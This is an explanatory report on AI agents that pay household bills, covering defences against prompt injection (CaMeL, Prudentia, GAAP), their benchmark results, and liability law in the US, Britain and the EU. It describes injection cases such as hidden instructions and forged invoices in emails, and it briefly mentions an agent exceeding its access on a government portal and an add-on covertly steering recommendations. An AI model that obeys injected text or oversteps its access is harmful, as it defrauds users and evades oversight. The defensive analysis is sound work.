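Meta's rule is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- **B:** It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

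The rule draws on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C also covers changes such as payments.

The bill-paying agent has all three properties, so under the rule it needs human approval or another reliable check, unless the customer removes a property. Without A, the agent would read only messages from trusted senders, which protects the customer unless someone breaks into the electricity company's mail system. Without B, it couldn't use the bank account. To restrict C, the customer could let the agent pay only accounts on a fixed list, or have it prepare payments for the customer to send.

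Splitting the job into two sessions can still leave it open to fraud. One session could read the inbox and note down the account number and amount, and another could make the payment. The second session never opens a stranger's email, but the note may contain a fraudster's account number. The note is therefore untrusted input, and the software has to keep track of where the number came from.

Meta warns that the rule doesn't replace least privilege or protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only genuine bills could still pay one twice.

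### How CaMeL would pay the bill

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps track of where values come from. It also gives planning and reading to separate models, an idea that Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces to a design he proposed in 2023. It could pay the electricity bill as follows:

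1. The customer asks the agent to pay this month's bill. The first model, the planner, sees the request but none of the customer's mail. It writes a short program that finds the latest email from the electricity company, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planner.
3. A second model reads the email. It has no tools and can only return the values the program asked for.
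4. The software labels both values as coming from an email. Anything calculated from them gets the same label.
5. Before paying, the software checks the values and their labels against a policy. For example, an account number from an email might have to match a saved payee, and the amount might have to be under $200. If a value fails the check, the software refuses the payment or asks the customer.

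Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the customer's bank statements to a stranger. The instruction may mislead the second model, but that model cannot send anything. The instruction never reached the planner, so the program has no step that sends mail.

If the email instead gives a fraudster's account number, the second model returns that number, and the policy stops the payment because the number doesn't match a saved payee. Willison's earlier design had no labels, so it could have paid the fraudster.

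A fixed program can also prevent some overreach. If the bank login fails, the agent can't search the computer for another password unless the planner included that step.

A false amount is harder to stop. Suppose the customer owes $140, but a convincing invoice asks for $190 and gives the correct account number. The payee matches and the amount is under the limit, so the software pays. It can't reject every amount that comes from an email, because genuine bills arrive that way too. An electricity company would probably credit the extra $50 to the next bill, but a dishonest builder the customer had paid before might keep it. The software could compare the invoice with the balance in the customer's online account, if the company offers one.

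The program may also pick the wrong email. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that has to book the Airbnb recommended by someone called Bob. A hastily written program searches for mail from "Bob" and treats the result as the right email.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison still finds such policies difficult after two decades of working on software security. But he points out that the design could improve privacy, because the company that runs the planner sees only the user's request. The second model can be smaller and might run on the user's own computer, which would partly address Whittaker's concern about private data reaching AI companies' servers.

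### What the protection costs

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that supply false information instead of instructions. For example, an attacker can write part of an email so that it looks like the start of a second email from someone the user trusts. The mail software treats the text as one message, but the model may read it as two. The agent then continues with the user's task, using information the trusted person never wrote.

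The evaluation used AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and workplace accounts, with GPT-5.2 as the model. It measured the task completion rate on 96 ordinary tasks without attacks and the attack success rate on 108 attacks of the new kind.

| Defence | How it works | Task completion rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 86.5% | 49.1% |
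| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable code to names such as "sender" | 83.3% | 28.7% |
| Progent | Checks each action against a policy | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| Strict CaMeL | Separates planning from reading and tracks all data | 36.5% | 0% |

The strict version of CaMeL also tracks indirect influence, such as when an email determines which part of the program runs next. The normal version let 23.1% of attacks through. Choi and colleagues traced these failures to a bug that removed labels when the second model extracted values. CaMeL's protection therefore depends on correct code as well as sound design.

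The 49.1% applies only to these new attacks, and only if the attacker knows how the agent formats its data. Ordinary injections succeeded in just 0.2% of 935 attempts on the undefended agent. The 36.5% may be too pessimistic for paying bills, because the steps are easier to plan in advance than in many other tasks. Choi and colleagues also added rules about what the agent could include in its final answer, which may have made CaMeL block more.

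Still, a completion rate that low would remove most of the benefit. In the earlier example, the bill took five minutes to pay by hand and one minute to delegate. If the customer did no checking but noticed each failure and paid by hand, an agent that completed 86.5% of such tasks would save an average of about three minutes and 20 seconds per bill. An agent that completed 36.5% would save about 50 seconds.

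Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to defences like CaMeL. The undefended agent gets credit for every task it finishes, though in many real products a person would have to approve its important actions. They say it would be fairer to compare how many tasks each agent can finish without asking anyone.

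They ran this comparison on AgentDojo with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. An agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without needing approval. Adding data labels and policy checks raised this to 35.5%, because the agent had to ask only when an action would break the policy. FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planner, reached 50.1%. Their own design, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the planner about the policy so that it could avoid actions that would break the policy.

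Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for an email once instead of asking them to approve each action that follows from it. If a trusted email lists ten tasks, this replaces ten prompts with one. But if the user vouches for a convincing forgery, they lose the protection against everything in it.

The argument is sound for people who would otherwise approve each action, but weaker for those who would let an undefended agent run unsupervised, because with the checks their agent would complete fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues also assumed that people would stop every attack they were asked to approve, although most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If people miss attacks, automatic checks are even more valuable. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that these checks don't stop a model from misunderstanding its task or making something up.

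### Newer designs that lose less

A defence can track an agent's data and still let the agent change its plan. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reorder a shirt. The agent has to get a verification code from the user's inbox to finish the purchase, and while there it reads an advertisement with an instruction to buy diet pills too. The software blocks the purchase of the pills because a rule requires the product to come from the user's order history. It then tells the agent which rule it broke and where to find an acceptable product, and the agent tries again.

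The design was tested on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks in which agents often have to respond to unexpected events. Using Qwen3 235B, an open model, the agent resisted every attack and completed 61% of tasks, more than an undefended agent using the same model. Its completion rate depended on the feedback. When the software ended each task at the first broken rule, completion fell by more than a third. When it gave only a general warning, the agent still did worse than with no defence.

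The result is impressive because other defences perform poorly on this benchmark. *AgentDyn* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, found that SecAlign, the model with extra training against injections, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) cite a score of 0% for CaMeL and attribute it to CaMeL's inability to adapt its plan.

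But writing the rules took work that a household couldn't do for every request. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them for each task, with examples that the researchers had corrected by hand. In some tests, the same document contained both the information the agent needed and the attack, so the software used a language model to look for instructions. An attacker might fool that model too. Across four benchmarks, attacks on Summers and colleagues' design succeeded between 0.2% and 14% of the time, but the researchers tried only one type of attack on AgentDyn and did not test the forged data that Choi and colleagues used.

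Better models won't necessarily solve the problem, because a design built around one model may not improve with the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will lose fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code. Yet Stanley and colleagues found that it did much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5, possibly just because CaMeL's instructions suit the newer model less well. They used GPT-5 for their comparison.

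### Tested workflows or controlled data

Geambasu and colleagues, at Google and Columbia University, think the underlying problem is that agents improvise. Developers normally spend weeks designing and testing software that moves money, while an agent writes its plan in seconds. They propose an AI Workflow Store, a shared library of tested procedures. An agent would look for a workflow that matches the request and fill in the details. If none existed, a team of coding agents would build one, test it against attacks and release it gradually. This would be expensive, but many users could share the cost.

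The extra time could also lead to a safer design. In the Airbnb example, the mail program could show a booking button beside recommendations that link to trusted sites. The user would choose the email, so the agent would not have to search an inbox full of messages from strangers. If an attacker fooled the model that finds recommendations, it might put a button in the wrong place, but it couldn't make a booking. A similar button could appear beside bills from known suppliers. This would be less convenient, since the user would have to open the message and click.

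The main drawback of limiting an agent to shared workflows is reduced flexibility. A workflow with fixed steps is predictable but handles few requests. Writing it as general instructions lets it handle more, with weaker guarantees about what the agent will do. Someone with an unusual request would have to wait for a new workflow or let the agent improvise. Bill payments are common enough to justify a shared workflow, but one with fixed steps would offer little more than a direct debit for regular bills. A flaw in a popular workflow could also affect everyone who used it.

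Geambasu and colleagues present this as a vision and report no measurements of how well it would work. The approach depends on coding agents producing safer workflows at a reasonable cost, and on enough people making similar requests.

Stanley and colleagues built a system called GAAP that lets agents improvise but controls where private data can go. The customer stores details such as a date of birth or passport number, each under its own label. The agent writes a plan using the labels, and separate software fills in the values. Before any detail is shared, the software checks whether the customer has allowed that recipient to have it. If the customer hasn't decided, it asks and saves the answer.

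GAAP also records what it has disclosed. Suppose an agent gives an airline a user's passport number to check in for a flight, and the user later asks the agent to forward the confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number, so GAAP checks whether the friend is allowed to see it. This works even if the model no longer has any record of the earlier task or an attacker has taken control of the model.

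In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, GAAP blocked all seven types of attack across 20 tasks. Two defences that relied on a language model's judgement each let five types succeed at least once. Assuming the user approved every disclosure, GAAP completed about as many tasks as an undefended agent on AgentDojo and 10% fewer on AgentDyn. Some failures came from instructions that GAAP generated too early. In one, an instruction barred the agent from ever retrying a checkout, but the shop then required a one-time code and another attempt.

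The protection made tasks slower and more expensive. Average time rose from 28 to 188 seconds, and the cost of running both benchmarks rose from $28.25 to $80.78 (about $0.18 to $0.51 per task). In a separate run of 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task, compared with 3.8 if it didn't remember the answers. A household that pays the same bills every month should be asked fewer questions over time.

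GAAP protects private data but doesn't ensure that the agent uses it correctly. In one test, an agent looking for a password-reset email chose one from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used that email without checking it. A bill-paying agent could likewise pay a false invoice while giving the bank only information the customer had allowed. GAAP would be most useful for the privacy risks that a payment limit leaves open, while a tested workflow could do more to prevent wrong payments. Stanley and colleagues say that developers could combine GAAP with a system such as CaMeL that also protects actions.

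### What products already use

Products have mostly adopted the simpler restrictions. OpenAI's Codex lets developers choose which websites it can reach. The company's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, gives the buttons and links on a page unpredictable codes, much like the random field names in Choi and colleagues' tests. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues wrote that Codex and GitHub Copilot relied on human confirmation for consequential actions because they lacked the information to determine when confirmation was unnecessary.

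Lockdown Mode, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), is the strictest option for ChatGPT users. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. It turns off Agent Mode and live connections to other services, and it lets ChatGPT read only saved copies of web pages. An attacker has far fewer ways to get data out, even if the model follows a malicious instruction.

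OpenAI says most people don't need it. Willison (2026) approves of the design but notes it implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect data from a determined attacker.

Organisations can choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available in Lockdown Mode. A company could therefore let ChatGPT read invoices but not send mail. A household that turns on Lockdown Mode gives up the agent that would have paid its bills. To keep using such an agent, the household would have to rely on limits outside it, such as a separate account that holds only enough money for the month's bills.

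## Who bears the loss and what the law requires

A separate account limits how much a household can lose, but someone still has to bear the loss. Suppose an agent with a customer's bank password copies an account number from a forged electricity bill and sends $1,000 to a fraudster, who then moves the money elsewhere. The customer could have set tighter limits, the bank could have delayed the payment, and the agent's developer could have built in a check on the account number. Most of the law that divides the loss among them predates AI agents.

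### The payment under US law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rule that implements it, Regulation E, cover transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A customer whose password is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and at most $500 if they take longer but report it within 60 days. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a report by the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, explains that the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

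These caps apply only to unauthorised transfers, meaning those that someone other than the customer makes without actual authority and that don't benefit the customer. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, a customer who gives a relative or co-worker a card or password and permission to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. For example, a customer who lends a friend a bank card to withdraw $50 can't make the bank refund the $500 the friend takes.

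An agent looks a lot like that friend. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, calls the question of whether the bank or the customer bears the loss "largely settled", and says that people who hand over their credentials are responsible for what follows, whether the recipient is human or AI. The Consumer Bankers Association is less sure, and asks what happens if an attacker takes control of the agent. Dickinson Bradshaw, another law firm, warns in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that banks could end up paying for agents' errors, partly because Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers. The argument about "incorrect" transfers seems weak here, since the bank sent the money exactly where it was instructed to.

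Goodwin is probably right about an agent that makes an honest mistake with a password the customer gave it. Attacks are harder to classify. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the password by fraud and then used it. In a prompt injection, the criminal never has the password but controls what the agent does with it. A court could decide that the criminal made the transfer, or that the agent did and the customer must bear the loss. The customer has a weaker case if the agent paid a forged bill, because it was still trying to do its job.

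Using a token instead of a password might also change who bears the loss. Regulation E, published by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an "access device" as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer may use to make transfers. The bank gives the token to the agent's company, and the customer never uses it. The customer could argue that they handed over no access device, and that the bank must therefore show they actually authorised a payment to the fraudster.

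Banks have tried to remove such doubts with new terms. Under Wells Fargo's terms, the bank has no duty to check whether an agent's instructions are within what the customer allowed, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). But the 1978 Act bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so a contract can't shift to the customer a loss that the Act puts on the bank. Wells Fargo's terms make an exception for protections required by law, and so does Bank of America's warning to its customers, according to *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026). The terms probably matter most where the law is unclear, because a customer who reads them may not bother to complain.

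In January, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued no guidance specific to payments made by AI agents. California has since begun examining the banks' terms, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect court cases over agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

### When the agent picks the payment method

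The customer's legal protection depends on how the agent pays. Under Regulation Z, liability for a disputed credit card purchase depends on whether the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks an agent that exceeds its instructions arguably has such authority. But a cardholder can also dispute charges for goods that never arrived or that they did not accept, and the merchant usually bears that loss. Wire transfers give the customer less protection. If the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment order even if nobody authorised it.

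The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for low fees may send payments through new systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections. An agent told to pay the electricity bill as cheaply as possible could lose the customer the right to a refund while saving a few cents.

The customer could instead claim against the developer. Goodwin says such disputes depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a flight that matches every stated preference but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user never asked for a workable connection, but no sensible person would have booked that ticket.

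A $1,000 claim is rarely worth a lawyer's fee, and many online services use arbitration clauses that stop customers from suing as a group. Participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims. Bill Demchak, who runs the bank PNC, says AI developers should bear responsibility for accidents with people's money.

Regulation E might already reach some developers. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that a "financial institution" can include a company that holds no accounts, if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A developer that gives customers a login for ordering bill payments might fit that description, and would then have to investigate errors much as a bank does. The developer could reply that it supplies software and leaves the transfers to the bank.

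### Britain and the EU

Under British and EU rules, if the customer did not consent to a payment, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35 in Britain or €50 in the EU. But customers bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent with their password. Banks could argue that giving the password to an agent against the bank's terms is grossly negligent. However, gross negligence means more than ordinary carelessness, and a court might hesitate to apply it to someone who used a popular product as its maker intended.

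If the customer did consent and the account number was wrong, the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Britain requires more in cases of fraud. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. But the scheme protects consumers who were deceived, so a bank could argue that it doesn't apply if a forged bill fooled only the agent.

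Britain and the EU also license companies that start payments from customers' bank accounts. If such a payment was unauthorised, the customer's bank refunds it, then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault. The company must hold insurance or a similar guarantee to cover this. A business whose agent pays bills for customers may need such a licence. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer probably has no licensed company to turn to.

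| How the agent paid the $1,000 | Who probably bears the loss | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| US bank transfer with a shared password | The customer | Whether a court treats an attacker as having made the transfer |
| US credit card | The customer or the merchant | Whether the agent had apparent authority, and what the seller delivered |
| US wire transfer | The customer | Whether the bank followed the agreed security procedure |
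| British bank transfer | Unclear | Whether fooling an agent counts as deceiving its user |
| Licensed payment service in Britain or the EU | The bank, then the service if at fault | Whether the customer consented |

### Does a user's permission let an agent in?

Amazon's case against Perplexity concerns an earlier step, when the agent enters a site that has forbidden it. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow this, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and won a temporary ban in March 2026.

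On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban and sent the case back to the lower court. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the court held that the user was that person and the assistant was a tool. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but in September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

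Amazon has lost only its argument that Perplexity was probably hacking. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and said websites can still enforce their terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the court left open other claims against Perplexity, such as those for civil wrongs. A court might also rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers and logs in from there. A user's permission therefore doesn't entitle an agent to enter a site. The site can still block the agent, as Amazon has blocked purchases through Meta's Muse.

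In a dispute with a customer, a bank could use the reasoning that helped Perplexity. If the agent is a tool and the user is the one acting, the bank could argue that the customer made the $1,000 transfer. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone else made it. The ruling interprets a different law, so courts wouldn't have to follow it in a payment case.

### Other people's messages

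The agent that found the forged bill also searched other people's messages in the inbox. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to someone who handles personal data purely for their own household, so a person who uses an agent to sort family mail probably has no GDPR obligations to the people who wrote to them. The exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the agent. If someone gives an agent access to a group chat, the other members could therefore have rights against the company, which they may never have heard of, but not against the friend who shared their messages.

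An organisation has no such exemption. If it decides why and how an agent uses personal data, it is the "controller" and bears the main responsibility. It needs a legal basis for reading the messages, must limit the agent to the data its purpose requires, and usually has to tell people what it is doing. The agent's supplier is normally a "processor", which may use the data only as the organisation instructs. A clinic that lets an appointment agent read every patient's file therefore can't blame its supplier for that decision. If the supplier also uses the messages to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that purpose.

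The GDPR also limits decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation can make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. The person can usually ask for a human to reconsider. These limits rarely apply when an AI agent moves a meeting or pays a bill, but they do apply when a landlord's AI agent reads a prospective tenant's application and sends a refusal by itself.

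An organization doesn't necessarily avoid the EU rule on automated decisions by having a person click "approve". Regulators expect the reviewer to actually consider the decision and to have the authority and competence to change it. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score on which lenders relied heavily. By the same logic, the risk scores in the Dutch childcare scandal might have counted as automated decisions even though officials examined the files.

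The EU AI Act adds a duty of human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that ranks job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps decide who gets public benefits. Their makers must take account of automation bias and design the systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent people to oversee them. The Act doesn't require human approval of every action, which is sensible because people approve requests so readily.

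An agent that pays a household's bills or tidies an inbox is not on the EU AI Act's high-risk list. A general-purpose agent can become high-risk if an employer sets it to rank job applicants, and the employer may also take on the maker's duties. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until then, the GDPR is the main EU-wide limit on leaving such decisions to an agent.

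### What governments have done about agents

Most government action aimed specifically at agents is advice or a plan. The table shows where it stood in early December 2026 and includes Visa's rules for comparison.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent standards from NIST, the US standards agency | In development since early 2026 | Nobody, as they are voluntary |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Published in January 2026 | Nobody |
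| Joint guidance from national cyber agencies | Published in 2026 | Nobody |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiries | Under way | The companies that must answer |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Nobody yet |
| Australia's AI safety law | Planned for 2027 | Nobody yet |
| Visa's rules for agent platforms | Updated in October 2026 | Companies in its network, by contract |

NIST is working on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do, information that banks say they lack. Under Singapore's framework, organisations should limit an agent's access before using it and name the people who answer for it. The cyber agencies, including those of the US, Britain and Australia, advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks and avoid giving agents broad access to sensitive systems. Although advice is not law, a customer could cite it in court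 as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI under its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices. Axios reported in October that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The companies must respond, but the inquiries create no new rules for anyone else.

The EU proposal would cover contracts that agents make for consumers. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, it would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let the consumer control the agent, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The disclosure rule could apply to agents like the OpenClaw add-on that secretly recommended products for commission.

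After the Medicare breach, the Australian government wants a dedicated regulator with standards for every company that offers the most advanced AI in the country, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). A review made 18 recommendations, including a duty to report misaligned behaviour and possible criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent harm, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). A reporting duty could have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia, but it wouldn't determine who pays for a misdirected electricity bill.

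Visa's rules may affect household payments sooner. Goodwin says a company that lets agents pay through Visa's network must register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records. Those records could settle many disputes about what a customer asked for. But the rules bind only companies in the network, and following them doesn't protect a company from its customers' claims.

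### Why insurers are wary

Insurance could spread these losses, but much existing cover was not designed for agents. A business policy against payment fraud often pays when a criminal deceives an employee, but an insurer might refuse a claim if the criminal deceived software. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Specialist insurers have begun to sell cover for AI failures, and some want to test the system before they insure it. They sell mainly to businesses, and households have far fewer options.

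Shared faults help explain the caution. Suppose an insurer covers a million households, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing $1,000. On average it pays $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely face more than about 1,100 of them in a year, so it needs little in reserve. If the losses instead come from a single fault that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of hitting every household at once, the average is still $1 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in the year the fault occurs. An insurer can limit this risk by capping its total payout or by covering customers of several unrelated agents, though the same attack may work on more than one of them.

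Insurers can also make agents safer by charging less to cover agents with spending limits or a delay on payments to new payees. This works only if insurers can check that the limits are in place, which is easiest for limits set at the bank.

### Who pays affects how much people delegate

People who keep the time an agent saves while others bear most of the risk will delegate too much. Suppose a customer lets an agent pay a bill without checking it. This saves the customer four minutes, worth $1.33 at $20 an hour, but carries an expected loss of $3, of which the customer bears $1 and the bank bears $2. The customer gains 33 cents by delegating, but the customer and the bank together lose $1.67. Economists call this moral hazard, and it can happen even when the customer is careful and honest.

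Some of the people who bear the risk get nothing in return. A friend whose medical news is in an inbox shared with an agent saves no time when the agent pays the owner's electricity bill, and can't refuse the agent access. The inbox's owner has little reason to take that friend's privacy into account. Taxpayers had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the agent, but they paid for the staff who investigated the Medicare breach.

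Putting the whole loss on the customer, as the banks' terms try to do, would discourage this kind of overuse but give everyone else less reason to be careful. Unlike a customer, the developer can retrain the model and see an attack that is reaching thousands of households. The bank can delay a payment to a new account. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses from accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. That is usually the developer when an agent obeys a hidden instruction, and usually the customer when the customer has switched off a payment limit after a clear warning.

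Strict liability, which would make developers pay for every loss even when they took reasonable care, could keep small developers out of the market. If a ten-person company's agent sent one $140 payment to the wrong account for each of 100,000 households, the company would owe $14 million. A company the size of Google could absorb that loss, and would face fewer competitors after the small company closed. Blocking agents also protects established businesses, such as banks that want to keep customers' deposits. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit said banning Perplexity's assistant from Amazon "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Disabled people could lose more than most if agents are blocked.

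The history of electronic payments suggests that protecting customers can help a new technology spread. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the caps in the 1978 Act with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to cards and electronic transfers. The card networks later promised customers that they would pay nothing for unauthorised purchases, which the law did not require, and funded this with fees on merchants. The association represents banks, which would like developers to share the cost of agents' mistakes. But its account is also an argument against the banks' own terms, because customers who expect to bear the loss from every error have good reason not to use agents for payments.

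The European licensing rules are one way to protect customers without requiring every developer to be rich. A small company can enter the market if it buys insurance, and customers get a refund before anyone establishes who was at fault. The premiums would raise the price of an agent, so customers would pay for more of the risk they create. But such insurance covers only payments, and a refund can't undo the disclosure of private information, such as a medical letter.

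## Comparing the time saved with the expected loss

A refund changes who pays for a mistake, but someone still pays. To see whether handing over a task is worthwhile overall, one can add up the losses of everyone involved and set them against the time the agent saves:

Net value per task = (time saved × value of time) − checking cost − expected loss

The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A task with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $2,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of losing $50 has an expected loss of $2 plus $0.50, or $2.50. The time saved is an average over all tasks, including those a person has to redo because the agent failed. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a similar model, in which deeper checks take more effort. For example, working out the answer again takes longer than a glance but finds more than the obvious errors.

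### How rare a loss has to be

When one kind of loss matters far more than the others, the formula gives a break-even probability for that loss. If the time saved is worth V, checking costs c, and a loss of size L has probability p, the net value of delegating is V − c − pL, so delegating breaks even when p = (V − c) ÷ L.

If an agent saves five minutes, an hour is worth $30 and nobody checks the result, the time saved is worth $2.50. The losses in this table are illustrative.

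| Task | Loss if it goes wrong | Break-even probability | Net value if 1 task in 1,000 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging a meeting | $50 for a missed appointment | 1 in 20 | $2.45 |
| Paying a bill | $2,000 sent to the wrong account | 1 in 800 | $0.50 |
| Updating an institution's records | $1 million for a data breach | 1 in 400,000 | −$997.50 |

An agent that mishandles one meeting in 50 is still worth using by this measure, but an agent that misdirects one payment in 50 would lose an average of $37.50 per bill. The limit for the institution looks extremely strict, but institutions repeat tasks far more often. An institution that ran 100,000 such tasks a year would save $250,000, enough to offset one breach every four years.

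The less time an agent saves, the lower the probability of loss must be for it to be worth using. In the earlier electricity bill example, the agent saved four minutes, before subtracting any time spent checking its work, and an hour was worth $20, so the break-even probability for a $2,000 loss is 1 in 1,500.

### When a check pays for itself

A one-minute check of the payment costs $0.50 at $30 an hour. It saves money only if it prevents more than $0.50 of expected loss, so it must lower the chance of losing $2,000 by more than 1 in 4,000. If the agent misdirects one payment in 1,000, the expected loss is $2 and the check has to catch more than a quarter of the errors. If the agent misdirects one in 10,000, the expected loss is $0.20, and even a perfect check costs more than it saves.

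People catch only some errors, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 39% of hidden faults. A customer who caught the same share of errors by an agent that misdirects one payment in 1,000 would prevent about $0.78 of expected loss per bill. That justifies a one-minute check, which costs $0.50, but a three-minute check costs $1.50 and would have to catch more than 75% of the errors to be worthwhile.

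*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) applies the same rule to individual sessions, with intervention only when the loss it is expected to avoid exceeds its cost. On 1,000 records of coding agents at work, the rule selected 18.8% of sessions for review. A method using a panel of AI models gave the same protection against the worst losses but reviewed 51.3%. The losses were estimated from public incidents, so the result supports choosing reviews carefully more strongly than it supports any particular dollar figure.

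Errors can also spread when later actions build on earlier ones that nobody reviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a model in which the harm per unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed. Suppose a review costs $0.50, and the harm per unreviewed action rises from $0.15 when almost everything is reviewed to $0.375 when nothing is. Reviewing about 22% of actions is then cheapest, but it saves only about a cent per action compared with reviewing none. An organisation would need good measurements to know whether the reviews were worthwhile.

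### Realistic values for time and losses

US government agencies put a price on people's time when they assess new rules and projects. The health department by default values time spent on unpaid activities at $20.27 an hour, the median wage after tax (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). For paid work, it doubles the wage before tax to cover benefits and overheads, which comes to $48.86 an hour at the median. The US transport department values personal travel time at $21.80 an hour for local trips and $28.20 for trips between cities (Caltrans, *Cal-B/C Federal Comparison of Value Matrix*, 2026).

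So $30 is high for a household and low for an office. With the health department's two values, the break-even probability for a $2,000 loss is about 1 in 1,200 for a household and 1 in 490 for an office. The value of saved time also depends on how unpleasant the task is. The transport department doubles the value of time spent waiting, and someone who finds forms exhausting could reasonably do the same for paperwork.

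Estimates of the loss vary much more. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts 248,070 cases in 2025 in which criminals tricked people or businesses into sending them money. Losses totalled £576.4 million, or about £2,320 per case. When the criminal posed as an organisation such as a utility company, the average loss was about £2,000, so the illustrative $2,000 is reasonable for a forged electricity bill. Consumers who paid a redirected invoice, such as one from a builder or a solicitor, lost about £12,200 on average. For a $12,000 loss, the break-even probability is 1 in 4,800. Fraudulent remote card purchases averaged only £132, and for a $132 loss, the break-even probability is about 1 in 53.

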